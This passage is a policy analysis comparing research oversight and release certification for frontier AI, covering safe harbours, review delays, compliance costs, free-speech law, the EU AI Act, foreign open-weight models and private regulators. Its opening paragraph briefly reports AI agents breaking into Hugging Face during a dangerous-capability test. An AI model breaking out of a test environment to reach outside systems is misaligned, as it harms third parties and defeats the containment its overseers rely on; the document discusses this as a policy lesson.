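One remedy is an exemption, such as the one for safety work in Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. If a law included such an exemption, companies would have an incentive to describe ordinary research as safety work. Legislators could instead base the exemption on how researchers conduct an experiment, requiring a written question, a sealed computer system, and a plan to delete the altered model afterwards. The exemption should lift waiting periods and penalties for creating the behaviour, but not the duty to contain it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of dangerous abilities, and an exemption that relaxed containment would have made such an accident more likely.

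A safe harbour is a legal promise not to punish a company that meets stated conditions. Reducing the reporting penalty from 4 to 1 is an example. The promise should protect a developer for finding and reporting a hazard, but not for leaving it in place. Suppose the law also cut the developer's liability for a reported hazard from 8 to 2. The developer would then test and report, but it would not spend 3 on a fix to avoid a liability of 2, so officials would know about the hazard but it would remain in the model. A safe harbour also needs a deadline, so that a company can't wait to see whether anyone else discovers the problem.

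Confidential reporting reduces a different part of the penalty, the damage to sales and reputation. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei would have developers disclose serious incidents publicly but share other sensitive material only with independent evaluators or regulators. This division is sensible because people whose systems a model has attacked need to know about it, whereas the public seldom needs the details of a contained experiment, and those details might help an attacker. But customers learn nothing from confidential reports, so confidentiality gives up the benefit in Polinsky and Shavell's model. The regulator would have to act on the reports itself and warn other developers whose models might have the same flaw.

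Developers also have to trust the officials who receive their reports. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who could shut it down. A developer that expects officials to misuse that power will see even a confidential report as dangerous. The law can make a safe harbour more credible by stating what officials may do with a report and letting the developer ask a court to enforce those limits.

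## What each approach costs innovation

The case for research oversight assumes that its cost is bearable (premise R4), and the case for certification needs a similar premise. Either policy can slow innovation in four ways. The first is delay while a developer waits for permission. The second is fixed compliance cost, the money a developer spends on staff, tests and paperwork however little it sells. The third is uncertainty about what officials will demand or when they will answer, which can lead a company to build the wrong safeguard or put off an investment. The fourth is that some research is never attempted because the rules make it too expensive or too risky. Company accounts don't show this lost research, so economists can only infer it from what researchers do when the rules change.

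### A month before release

Executive Order 14409 gives the government up to 30 days with a model, and Hassabis proposed the same limit for his standards body. Although a month would be short for a drug review, it is a long time for a frontier model. If the median time a model spends at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index is seven weeks, a 30-day review lasts about 61 percent as long as the period in which the developer hopes to sell the leading model.

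How much a pre-release review costs a developer depends on whether its rivals have to wait too. Suppose a developer would have the best model on sale for 49 days before a rival launched its own. If only that developer faces a 30-day review, its lead shrinks to 19 days. If the rival faces the same review, both launches move back by 30 days and the lead stays at 49. The developer then earns its revenue a month later, which at a 15 percent annual cost of capital costs it about 1.2 percent of that revenue. Customers lose more than that, because they get every new model a month later.

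Anthropic has delayed a model when no rule made its rivals wait. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter post, quotes Amodei as saying that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Claude Mythos back from February to June. Amodei has an interest in making the sacrifice look large. But Anthropic's share prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

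The agency would also need enough examiners to meet a 30-day limit. If ten developers each submitted eight models a year, it would have six or seven reviews under way at any time. With staff for only four, it could finish about 49 reviews a year, and the backlog would grow by about 31 models a year. But a developer that already spends three weeks on final tests and a limited preview might lose little more than a week, if the certifier can review the model during those three weeks.

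Dean Ball of Hyperdimensional, who works at OpenAI but says he isn't speaking for it, argues that delaying releases hurts developers commercially. Frontier models are very expensive to train, and developers recover a significant part of the cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Every week of delay therefore shortens the most profitable period. If that period would have lasted 120 days and its end date is fixed, a 30-day delay removes a quarter of it.

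This again assumes that the rule delays one company but not its competitors. Margins shrink because competitors arrive, so a rule that delays them equally leaves the profitable period as long as before. Ball's argument is strongest when officials clear one company faster than another, or when the strongest competitor is a foreign open-weight model that nobody reviews. It was also stronger when he wrote in June, because the government was then holding models back with no end date. He pointed out that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred approved customers. That is a good objection to an indefinite restriction, but a month's review wouldn't change how many customers a data centre eventually serves.

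Ball also argues that safeguards improve through use. He says AI safety can't be worked out purely by thinking about it, just as nobody could have invented the cybersecurity industry when software was new. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with some extremely restrictive safeguards. Ball disagreed with some of those decisions, though he thought caution was probably prudent. With large-scale use, Anthropic could have made the model more useful without making it less safe.

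The argument for learning from customers is stronger for usefulness than for safety. A filter against hacking can let an attack through or block an honest programmer. Hired testers can invent attacks, but they can't easily imagine everything that millions of honest people will ask for, so a developer needs customers to find the honest requests its filter blocks. Customers also reveal new attacks, which is an acceptable way to learn about minor ones but a terrible way to learn that a model will help someone make a pathogen. A limited preview during the review would provide some of the same evidence.

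Delay also affects innovation outside the AI companies. Ball cites Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of how technologies spread, who argues that an economy benefits from a general-purpose technology only once it has spread widely. Users discover what the technology is for, and some of the best uses may come from new companies that would never be on a short list of approved customers. A month-long review delays those discoveries by a month, and restricting a model to a hundred large companies could prevent some of them.

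### Not knowing what will pass

According to Ball, the larger problem in June was that nobody knew the requirements for release, including the officials who enforced them. He compares this to the cryptocurrency industry of the early 2020s, where even most hardcore libertarians came to prefer clear regulation to unpredictable enforcement. But he also thought a safety standard written in June might be irrelevant by September, so a clear rule may not stay useful for long.

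Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, measured a similar problem in medicine by comparing how long American regulators took to approve the first high-risk device of a new kind, such as the first coronary stent, with how long they took to approve later ones. Approval took 34 percent, or 7.2 months, longer for the pioneers, which implies roughly 28 months for them and 21 for the followers. Earlier studies of drugs, by contrast, had found that regulators favoured early movers. Stern put the cost of the extra delay at $6.7 million, compared with an average of $94 million to bring such a device to market, according to Fierce Biotech's *Study*.

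*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* reports that approval times were largely unrelated to how novel the technology was, but fell when the regulator published objective guidelines. Stern looked at nine kinds of device for which the FDA had issued formal guidance and found that approval times for later entrants fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*. Much of the pioneers' delay therefore seems to come from the regulator's lack of a settled procedure.

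The 7.2-month delay doesn't carry over to AI, since a frontier model would be out of date by then. A proportional delay on a 30-day review would be about ten days. The remedy carries over better. An agency that publishes what evidence it wants and how it will judge it should reach decisions faster. But guidance on stents can serve for years, whereas each new frontier model may have an ability that the last guidance didn't mention. In that sense, frontier developers are pioneers with almost every model. An agency could reduce the problem by updating its guidance on a fixed date each quarter, so that developers at least know when the rules will change.

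Research oversight creates uncertainty earlier than certification does. A developer ordered to stop halfway through training may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model it can't finish, whereas one whose finished model fails certification can still use it internally while fixing the fault. Amodei's capability standards would reduce this risk if officials wrote them before training began, because a developer could then put the required safeguards in place beforehand.

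### Fixed costs and small firms

Lyons shares David Sacks's objection that fixed costs favour big laboratories. He adds that licensing reduces the number of competitors and makes the remaining ones standardise their products to meet the requirements, so they compete in fewer ways. He notes that economists were less surprised than most people when Altman asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023.

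The best evidence for this objection also comes from medical devices, which the FDA puts in three classes. A class III device, the riskiest, needs full approval supported by clinical evidence. A class II device usually needs only a finding that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The maker of a class I device generally just registers its factory. A survey of 204 mostly young companies found that the average regulatory cost was $75 million for the class III process and $24 million for class II.

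In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied what happened when the agency moved established kinds of device into a lighter class. Rogers compared each kind, before and after the change, with others that had similar records but stayed in their class, then repeated the comparison with two other control groups: devices for similar ailments, and devices the agency moved only later. The agency moved twelve kinds of device from class III to class II on its own initiative, and a larger group from class II to class I.

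| Outcome | Class III to class II | Class II to class I |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Patents and new device submissions rose by 140 to 337 percent | Patents rose by 62 percent, but not significantly against the preferred controls |
| New firms | Up 600 percent, counting device submissions | Up 72 percent, counting patents |
| Price of procedures using the devices | No clear change | Down 32 percent |
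| Safety | No consistent change, but a possible rise in hospitalisations | Hospitalisations fell by 61 to 71 percent |

The 600 percent increase started from a low base. Each kind of device attracted about one new firm every ten years before the change and about seven afterwards. Small and inexperienced firms clearly responded most. After the move to class II, device submissions rose by about 850 percent among the firms with the least experience of FDA approval and by about 50 percent among those with the most. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* likewise found that small firms were less likely to be pioneers. Sacks and Lyons are therefore right that approval processes can favour incumbents.

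Safety surprisingly improved after devices moved to the lightest regulation, and Rogers attributes this mainly to the courts. Class II clearance had given manufacturers a legal defence against lawsuits from injured patients, which they lost when their devices moved to class I. Safety then improved most at large companies, which can't escape damages through bankruptcy as easily as small ones. When the agency moved another group of devices in 2015, their makers had already lost that defence, and safety didn't improve. This gives some support to replacing certification with liability, but only for harms where the developer can afford to pay the damages.

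The effect on safety also depended on the technology's age. In Rogers's estimates, moving a type of device from class III to class II tended to make it less safe if it had been around for less than about 30 years, and safer if it had been around for longer. For moves from class II to class I, the break-even age was about 63 years. By 30 November 2026, ChatGPT had been out for four years. Years may be a poor measure of experience for a product with so many users, but frontier models are by definition the newest of their kind. Rogers calls review before sale "a compelling approach for high-risk, groundbreaking innovations". The study gives much better support for loosening the rules on older AI models than for having no rules on the newest.

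Legislators can answer Sacks with thresholds and exemptions. If compliance cost $24 million, to use that figure only as an illustration, it would equal 2.4 percent of a developer's $1 billion training budget. For a company with a $10 million budget, it would be more than twice the whole budget, so an exemption would matter a great deal. At ARI's threshold of $100 million a year in training costs, it would equal 24 percent of the budget, giving developers a strong reason to keep their spending just below the threshold. Phasing in the duties as spending rises would avoid this jump in costs, as would a public subsidy for a company's first review.

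Sacks's complaint about the "long tail" of small custom models, which VandeHei and Allen quote, applies more to certification than to research oversight. A company that makes fifty small models could have to certify each one, whereas oversight applies to the company as a whole, and its burden grows mainly with the amount of frontier research the company does. A certification law could remove most of the burden on small custom models by exempting customised versions of a model that the certifier has already tested in its most dangerous forms.

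The drawback of thresholds is that they leave out small models that may still be dangerous. The device studies probably overstate how much approval would discourage newcomers at the frontier. A company that wants to build a frontier model already needs hundreds of millions of dollars for computing, so another $24 million is unlikely to stop it.

### Whether approval can win customers

Supporters of approval reply that a trusted certificate creates demand. For example, a hospital might gain 10 from a sound AI model and lose 40 from a faulty one. If it believes that a quarter of models are faulty, it expects to lose 2.5 by buying one, so it doesn't buy. If a certifier approves 90 percent of sound models and a third of faulty ones, only about 11 percent of approved models are faulty, and the hospital can expect to gain about 4.5 by buying one. It then buys, as does every other customer with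 the same doubts, and none of them has to pay for its own tests.

The certificate has this effect only if the certifier rejects enough faulty models. If it approved everything, a quarter of approved models would still be faulty and the hospital wouldn't use them.

Rogers's results suggest that for established devices the burden of approval outweighed any gain in trust, since new firms entered the market when the rules were relaxed. But doctors had known those kinds of device for decades. Buyers know less about a new AI model, so they could learn more from a certificate.

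The larger problem is that most of the 2026 proposals concentrate on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, which mainly threaten people other than the customer. A bank wants to know whether a model will give its customers bad advice, and a certificate about biological weapons doesn't help with that. The certificate might still reassure the bank that the model will stay available. After the government's sudden action against Fable 5, a company that builds a product on a frontier model has reason to worry that officials will make the model unavailable overnight, and that should be less likely if the model has passed a known standard.

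### Research that nobody attempts

In Rogers's data, submissions of new products jumped as soon as medical devices moved from class III to the less strictly regulated class II, partly because companies could now sell products that costly approval had held up. Patents rose gradually over the following years, which suggests that companies had begun research they wouldn't have done under the stricter rules. A study of compliance costs before the change would have missed both effects.

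These are rules on sales, so they affect research by making its results less profitable. Research oversight affects research directly, so American controls on dangerous pathogens are a closer precedent for it. After the attacks of 2001, two laws restricted who could work with pathogens such as anthrax and added many procedural steps. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, compared the scientific literature on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws. They counted papers, authors and newcomers to the field, and traced which organisations published together. For comparison, they followed research on *Klebsiella*, another bacterium.

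The field grew and published more papers in total, but government funding had also greatly increased, and each dollar produced fewer papers. According to Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*, scientists published 17 anthrax papers per million dollars before the laws and only three afterwards. For Ebola, the number fell from 14 to six. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act* adds that the laws restricted international collaboration. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) summarises the study as finding that the restrictions made research more costly but didn't stifle it.

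The rules may not explain all of the higher cost. A sudden increase in funding pays for buildings and training that produce papers only years later, and it attracts people who are new to the subject. Comparison with the control bacterium helps rule out changes across microbiology, but not the effects of a surge in funding for one small field. Counting papers also gives major and minor discoveries equal weight.

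If the rules did cause the whole decline, a laboratory with a fixed budget would have published less than a fifth as many anthrax papers as before. This matters for AI because a new oversight law might not come with new research money. Frontier developers could afford higher costs, but university laboratories and small safety nonprofits often couldn't. Whether they would face such costs depends on what the law requires. Requiring a few large developers to file quarterly reports wouldn't affect a university. Background checks for everyone who studies a dangerous model, or a ban on sharing such a model across borders, would be much more like the pathogen laws.

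Some of the lost research could have made people safer. *Pathogen Security* describes a warning by Casadevall and Relman that the pathogen rules might hinder work on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable. Rules on AI research could similarly hinder safety researchers who deliberately create dangerous behaviour to study it. We can't tell from the published literature how serious this loss is, because a scientist who switches to a less regulated microbe still publishes, and nobody knows what the abandoned project would have found.

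### The price of a waiting period

The research delay from Amodei's proposed waiting period is easier to calculate. Suppose the wait lasts *w* days, and the developer's research would go *s* times as fast with the new model as with the older models it can still use. The work it does during the wait would have taken *w*/*s* days with the new model, so the delay is *w* − *w*/*s* days, or *w*(1 − 1/*s*).

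| Length of wait | *s* = 1.1 | *s* = 1.25 | *s* = 2 | *s* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.3 days | 2.8 days | 7 days | 10.5 days |
| 60 days | 5.5 days | 12 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 75 days | 6.8 days | 15 days | 37.5 days | 56.3 days |
| 90 days | 8.2 days | 18 days | 45 days | 67.5 days |

A 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range, delays research by 15 days if the new model makes research 25 percent faster and by 37.5 days if it makes research twice as fast. The delay can never exceed the wait, however capable the model is.

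Nobody has published a good estimate of *s*. METR's central estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was 1.9 times, and Infobae gives its wider range as 1.3 to 3. Thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that Anthropic's own estimate was at least 1.5 some six weeks before METR's report. All these figures compare the company's pace with its pace in an earlier period, and several generations of models contributed to the change, so the gain from one new model over its immediate predecessor is probably smaller.

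Employees' estimates imply a larger gain, though METR considers them very weak evidence. The Indian Express reports that employees claimed a 12-fold speed-up with Anthropic's most capable internal model, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, that would make *s* about 2 for the newer model. But if AI doubled the speed of half the company's work and left the rest unchanged, *s* would be only 1.33 and the 75-day wait would set the company back about 19 days.

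Small delays can still add up. If each model had to wait 75 days, a developer that finishes one every 45 days would always have at least one waiting. If each model makes research 10 percent faster than the last, each wait sets research back 6.8 days. Eight waits in a year would set it back about 54 days, or roughly 15 percent of the year's progress.

A waiting period slows research more as models become more capable, which opponents consider bad design and supporters consider the purpose of the rule. A model that barely helps with research poses little danger of recursive self-improvement, and waiting to use it delays almost nothing. If a model could quadruple the speed of research, its developer might otherwise build several more generations before anyone understood the first, and the rule would prevent most of that acceleration during the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines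 plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes Amodei as saying that waiting periods would "prevent it from accelerating out of control". A fixed tax on research would cost the same whether or not a model posed this danger.

Amodei thinks delaying better models has a downside. He writes that he entered the field because he expected AI to speed up biomedical research, and a rule that delays better models also delays whatever medicine they would have produced. But he thinks the safety benefit outweighs this loss. In September, he argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

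Waiting periods alone would take a long time to add up to that year. If each 75-day wait gained 37.5 days, it would take about ten waits to gain 365 days, and if each gained 15 days, it would take about 24. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version would take 52 waits even at *s* = 2. The benefit also depends on what the developer does while it waits. Anthropic says that its six-week delay in pretraining allowed it to move staff to security work and to find and fix over 18,000 security issues. But a developer could spend the whole 75 days on capability research with its previous model without breaking the rule, and the public would then bear the delay and learn very little about the new model.

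## What the law allows and whom each approach reaches

An American law that let officials stop a training run or refuse a release would probably be challenged in court. The First Amendment bars Congress from abridging freedom of speech, and some AI research and software may count as speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines two policies that could conflict with it: requiring official approval before a developer trains or releases a model, and classifying dangerous AI research as a state secret. Mark and Scher's doubts about classification are more persuasive because they both favour restricting dangerous AI.

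### When AI counts as speech

The best-known precedent concerns encryption software, which the United States controlled as a munition in the 1990s. A researcher named Bernstein needed a licence to publish a program he had written. A district court agreed with him that the code was speech, since he used it to explain his ideas to others. The appeals court did not extend this ruling to object code, the version of a program that only gives instructions to a machine.

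Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them. A model's weights are more like object code, because nobody exchanges ideas by discussing trillions of parameters one at a time. Text that a person produces with a model is probably that person's speech. All of this is unsettled, because the Bernstein decision does not bind other courts and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software or a model's output is speech. Mark and Scher therefore advise legislators to assume that protection is strong.

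Much of research oversight should avoid free-speech problems, because it regulates what a company does, not what it communicates. A supervisor who reads usage logs, or bars a developer from using a model to work on its successor for 60 days, doesn't stop anyone from publishing. Free-speech problems arise when officials forbid researchers to publish a method. A law that made developers publish opinions about their own products could also be challenged as compelled speech.

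### Secrets and licences

A prior restraint is a government order that prevents speech before it happens, and courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971 the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified study of the Vietnam War. The government lost because it had not shown that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The study's classification alone was not enough to block publication.

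In 1979, the government persuaded a judge to bar *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The government dropped the case after a newspaper soon published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

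Mark and Scher think a similar scheme for AI research would survive only where the government had hard evidence of danger. The hacks of 2026 are some evidence that models can do real damage, but a court would want to know whether publishing a particular training method would cause irreparable harm, and the hacks don't prove that it would.

A licensing scheme is easier to defend. Courts accept one that restricts speech if it sets clear standards, requires prompt decisions, lets applicants go to court, and makes the government justify a refusal. The rule itself faces strict scrutiny if it targets what people say, meaning it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. If it applies regardless of content, it faces intermediate scrutiny and must be substantially related to an important interest, such as highway safety.

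A test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon examines the text the model produces, so a court could well apply strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher think the government could still win. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups in the case planned an imminent attack on the United States. Help with biological weapons fits this precedent well, but a judge might find the risk of losing control of AI too speculative. Lower courts have also upheld limits on software based on what it does, including nuclear simulation software and code for making untraceable guns.

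Safety cases put the burden of proof on the developer, which conflicts with the requirement that the government justify a refusal. If courts treated a release as speech, an agency might not be able to refuse permission just because the developer had failed to convince it. Legislators could reduce this risk by listing what a safety case must establish. The agency could then justify a refusal by citing the requirement the developer had not met.

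### What Congress would have to write

An executive order could not establish either approach. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a question of major economic or political significance. Since 2024, courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of their powers. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the authority to license frontier models or classify AI research. They consider the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to make developers report on their models, a poor substitute because its purpose is to secure supplies for national defence.

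Even with a new statute, an agency would struggle to keep its standards current. The White House can take 90 days to review a proposed rule. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House can take another 90 days to review the final version. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule or answer the comments. At its pace from July to October 2026, Anthropic would finish five more models in that time.

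Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from these steps. But public comment is also a safeguard, since it makes officials explain a rule before it takes effect. Congress could keep the full procedure for the basic standard and exempt only technical updates, such as replacing a test that has become too easy.

### Europe's exclusions for research

The European Union's AI Act lets developers release a general-purpose model without prior approval. They assess and document their own models, and the European Commission can intervene. Article 2(6) exempts AI that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a developer puts the AI on the market or into service.

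The second exclusion may end earlier than it appears to, because Kwon and Casper read the Act as saying that a company puts a system into service when it uses the system internally. The Act's scope clause mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market. But Kwon and Casper cite Recital 97, an explanatory passage under which a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Developers usually do this when they deploy a model internally, since they connect it to tools and company code.

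This is a reasonable reading, but a recital only guides interpretation, and the boundary is untested. Coverage also depends on where the developer uses the model. A company that runs an unreleased model on American computers for American staff may not have put anything into service in the EU.

The Act's code of practice fills part of the gap for the developers that sign it. They agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. But they set their own risk levels and decide what is acceptable. They must send the Commission a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For a model they keep inside the company, the Commission mainly receives a general description of their safety procedures. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other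 way that it complies with the Act.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers extend only as far as the duties they enforce, so their use on an unreleased model may depend on whether judges accept Kwon and Casper's reading of Recital 97.

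### Foreign developers and open weights

A country can control its own market much more easily than it can control a laboratory abroad. Certification binds any developer that wants to offer a model in the country, while research oversight requires something there to inspect, such as staff or computers. New York's RAISE Act, for example, covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state.

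In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) describes a registry that would make access to the market conditional on disclosing information about development. A developer would register each frontier model and tell the government, in confidence, its size, its training data, the tests it had undergone and its known risks. The model wouldn't have to pass any test to be registered. But a business that bought access to an unregistered model would face penalties, much as an employer does for hiring someone without checking their right to work. A foreign developer would therefore have to register or lose its business customers. If officials discovered a serious danger, they could suspend the registration, and customers' software could check the model's status each time it called the model.

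A government could require foreign developers to let it inspect their research before they can sell in the country. This would extend research oversight abroad, but some developers might leave the market rather than agree, and foreign governments might forbid their companies to admit the inspectors.

| Developer | Research oversight | Release certification |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic, sells access through its own servers | Applies throughout | Applies at release, and officials can withdraw approval |
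| Domestic, uses the model only internally | Applies throughout | Does not apply |
| Domestic, publishes the weights | Applies to the work before and after publication | Applies before publication, but cannot recall copies |
| Foreign, sells access in the country | Applies only to local staff and computers, unless inspection is a condition of sale | Applies at release |
| Foreign, publishes the weights | Little or no hold | Can bind local companies that host or sell the model, but hardly anyone who downloads it |

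The last row matters more now than when Hadfield wrote that open-weight models fell below her threshold because they were considerably smaller than GPT-4. In July 2026 TechCentral described the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI as closing in on frontier capabilities. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from broad access, and he released the company's latest model openly. Hassabis doesn't explain how his standards body would make Chinese developers submit such models.

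A ban on downloading foreign weights would be hard to enforce, and American users could challenge it. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive even foreign propaganda, because the First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers. If Mark and Scher are right that weights aren't speech, the users would probably lose, but that isn't certain yet.

Certification by one powerful country can also affect people who had no part in making its laws. The June shutdown of two Anthropic models cut off users worldwide. TechCentral, a South African publication, points out that Hassabis's plan gives African governments no say in a body that could decide which models reach their countries.

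### Who would do the examining

A government agency answers to the public but struggles to hire experts. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds two political objections. First, AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and many others, and a central regulator would give them one office to lobby. They might ask it to require a licensed professional to check an AI model's work. Second, Congress might underfund the agency. Export controls on AI chips have had bipartisan support, yet Ball reports that the bureau enforcing them lacks money and relies on outdated computer systems.

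The lobbying objection is strong against an agency with power over every use of AI, but much weaker against one limited by law to a few catastrophic dangers and a handful of companies. The funding objection applies to both, though fees from developers could help cover the costs.

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed an alternative called regulatory markets. The government would decide what outcome it wanted, such as a model that makes it no easier for a terrorist to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. It would license several private regulators, which would work out the technical requirements and compete for developers' business. Every developer would have to hire one and stay in good standing with it. Hadfield hopes the competition would attract investment in better ways to test and monitor AI, which governments cannot easily fund or invent.

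Private regulators would have an obvious reason to please their customers. Hadfield replies that a regulator would lose its whole business if the government revoked its licence, and that this threat would be credible because other regulators could take over its customers. She thinks private regulators would probably be no more likely to be captured than public officials, who face lobbying, tight budgets and the lure of industry jobs.

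This reply depends on the government noticing when a private regulator has failed. It could notice if the outcome were something it can measure, such as the accident rate of self-driving cars. But if the outcome is a catastrophe that has never happened, a lax regulator and a strict one could have identical records for years. The government would then have to examine the regulators' methods, which takes much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to let it do without.

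The market would also be very small. If three regulators shared eight developers, the average regulator would have fewer than three customers, and losing one would cost it more than a third of its revenue. It would find it hard to fail a developer. ARI's government-run fund for paying examiners deals with this problem better, though it gives up some of the competition Hadfield wants.

Ball's version, which draws on Hadfield and Clark's, is voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies, and a developer that met one body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The body would audit the developer every year. It would assess the company and its internal practices as well as individual models, so Ball's certificate is closer to research oversight than to release certification. A developer would lose the protection if it had been reckless,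 deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also remain liable for harm from its own use of a model, so the protection would not cover the Hugging Face attack.

To stop developers from choosing the most lenient body, Ball would have the commission revoke the licence of any body that behaved negligently. All of that body's customers would then lose their protection from lawsuits, even those that had done nothing wrong, so developers would have a reason to avoid lax certifiers. He admits that the penalty is blunt. The commission might hesitate to use it against a body that covered half the industry. A bigger drawback is that protection from lawsuits gives a developer less reason to fix a hazard that its certifier has missed. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million, which would preserve the incentive to prevent larger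 ones.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers who chose certification would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury and property damage. Illinois's SB 315 instead requires outside audits of large frontier developers. The developer still decides whether to release a model, so SB 315 is a form of research oversight carried out by private auditors.

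The industry-funded body Hassabis proposes could match industry salaries, and because it would have no competitors, developers couldn't shop around for a lenient examiner. But it would depend on money from the companies it examined, and the government couldn't easily close it if it failed, because nothing would be ready to replace it. Federal supervision is the main protection against capture by the industry. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, on which Hassabis based his proposal, needs the Securities and Exchange Commission's approval for every rule it adopts, and an AI body would need a supervisor with comparable powers and enough expertise to use them.

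### Protecting developers from officials

Officials with the power to block dangerous models could also use it to block a safe one, to punish a critic or help a rival. They could also use safety rules to influence what models say about politics. Mark and Scher distinguish safety testing from censorship, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek R1's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. But they concede that safety training can shift a model's political leanings by accident, and an official could exploit a vague standard to shift them deliberately.

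Published criteria, deadlines and courts each limit officials' power to block a model. A judge can check a decision against the criteria, and a deadline stops officials from blocking a model by never deciding. The June shutdown of Anthropic's models had neither published criteria nor a deadline.

A company that officials have singled out can also sue for unequal treatment. In a 2000 case, an Illinois village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from a homeowner before it would connect her to the water supply, though it asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court allowed her claim because she said the difference was irrational. Anthropic made a similar complaint when it said its rivals' models could do the same things. But the government only has to offer a rational reason for treating a company differently, and Mark and Scher think such claims would rarely succeed against an AI regulator.

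The right to due process gives more protection to a developer that already has a licence than to one that has never had one, because the first has more to lose. In 1971 the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend uninsured drivers' licences after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether they might be at fault. Mark and Scher recommend that licences expire unless renewed, so that no developer acquires a permanent right to one. Regular renewal helps a regulator whose standards keep changing, but it also gives officials repeated opportunities to put pressure on a company.

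In an emergency, officials can act first and hold the hearing afterwards, as courts have long allowed when inspectors seize diseased food. ARI's 72-hour limit on emergency orders would keep this exception short. Anthropic's October draft would remove it by requiring a judge's order first. That protects developers better but might delay action by days during a fast-moving attack.

Officials' abuse of power is harder to detect when they halt research than when they block a release. Customers notice if a product disappears, but outsiders may never hear about a cancelled training run. The developer may also stay silent because it will soon need the same officials' goodwill. A law on research oversight should therefore require officials to give written reasons for every order and let developers challenge orders in a closed court. The regulator could publish the number of orders and the general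 grounds for them without revealing secrets.

These safeguards would protect developers only from the new law's own powers. TechCentral notes that Hassabis's standards body would leave the government's export-control powers in place, so a determined administration could ignore the body and repeat what it did in June. Congress could prevent this by making the new procedure the only way to block a model on safety grounds. The procedure would then have to cover internal use as well as release, or officials would lose the older powers without gaining a way to stop a dangerous model inside a laboratory.
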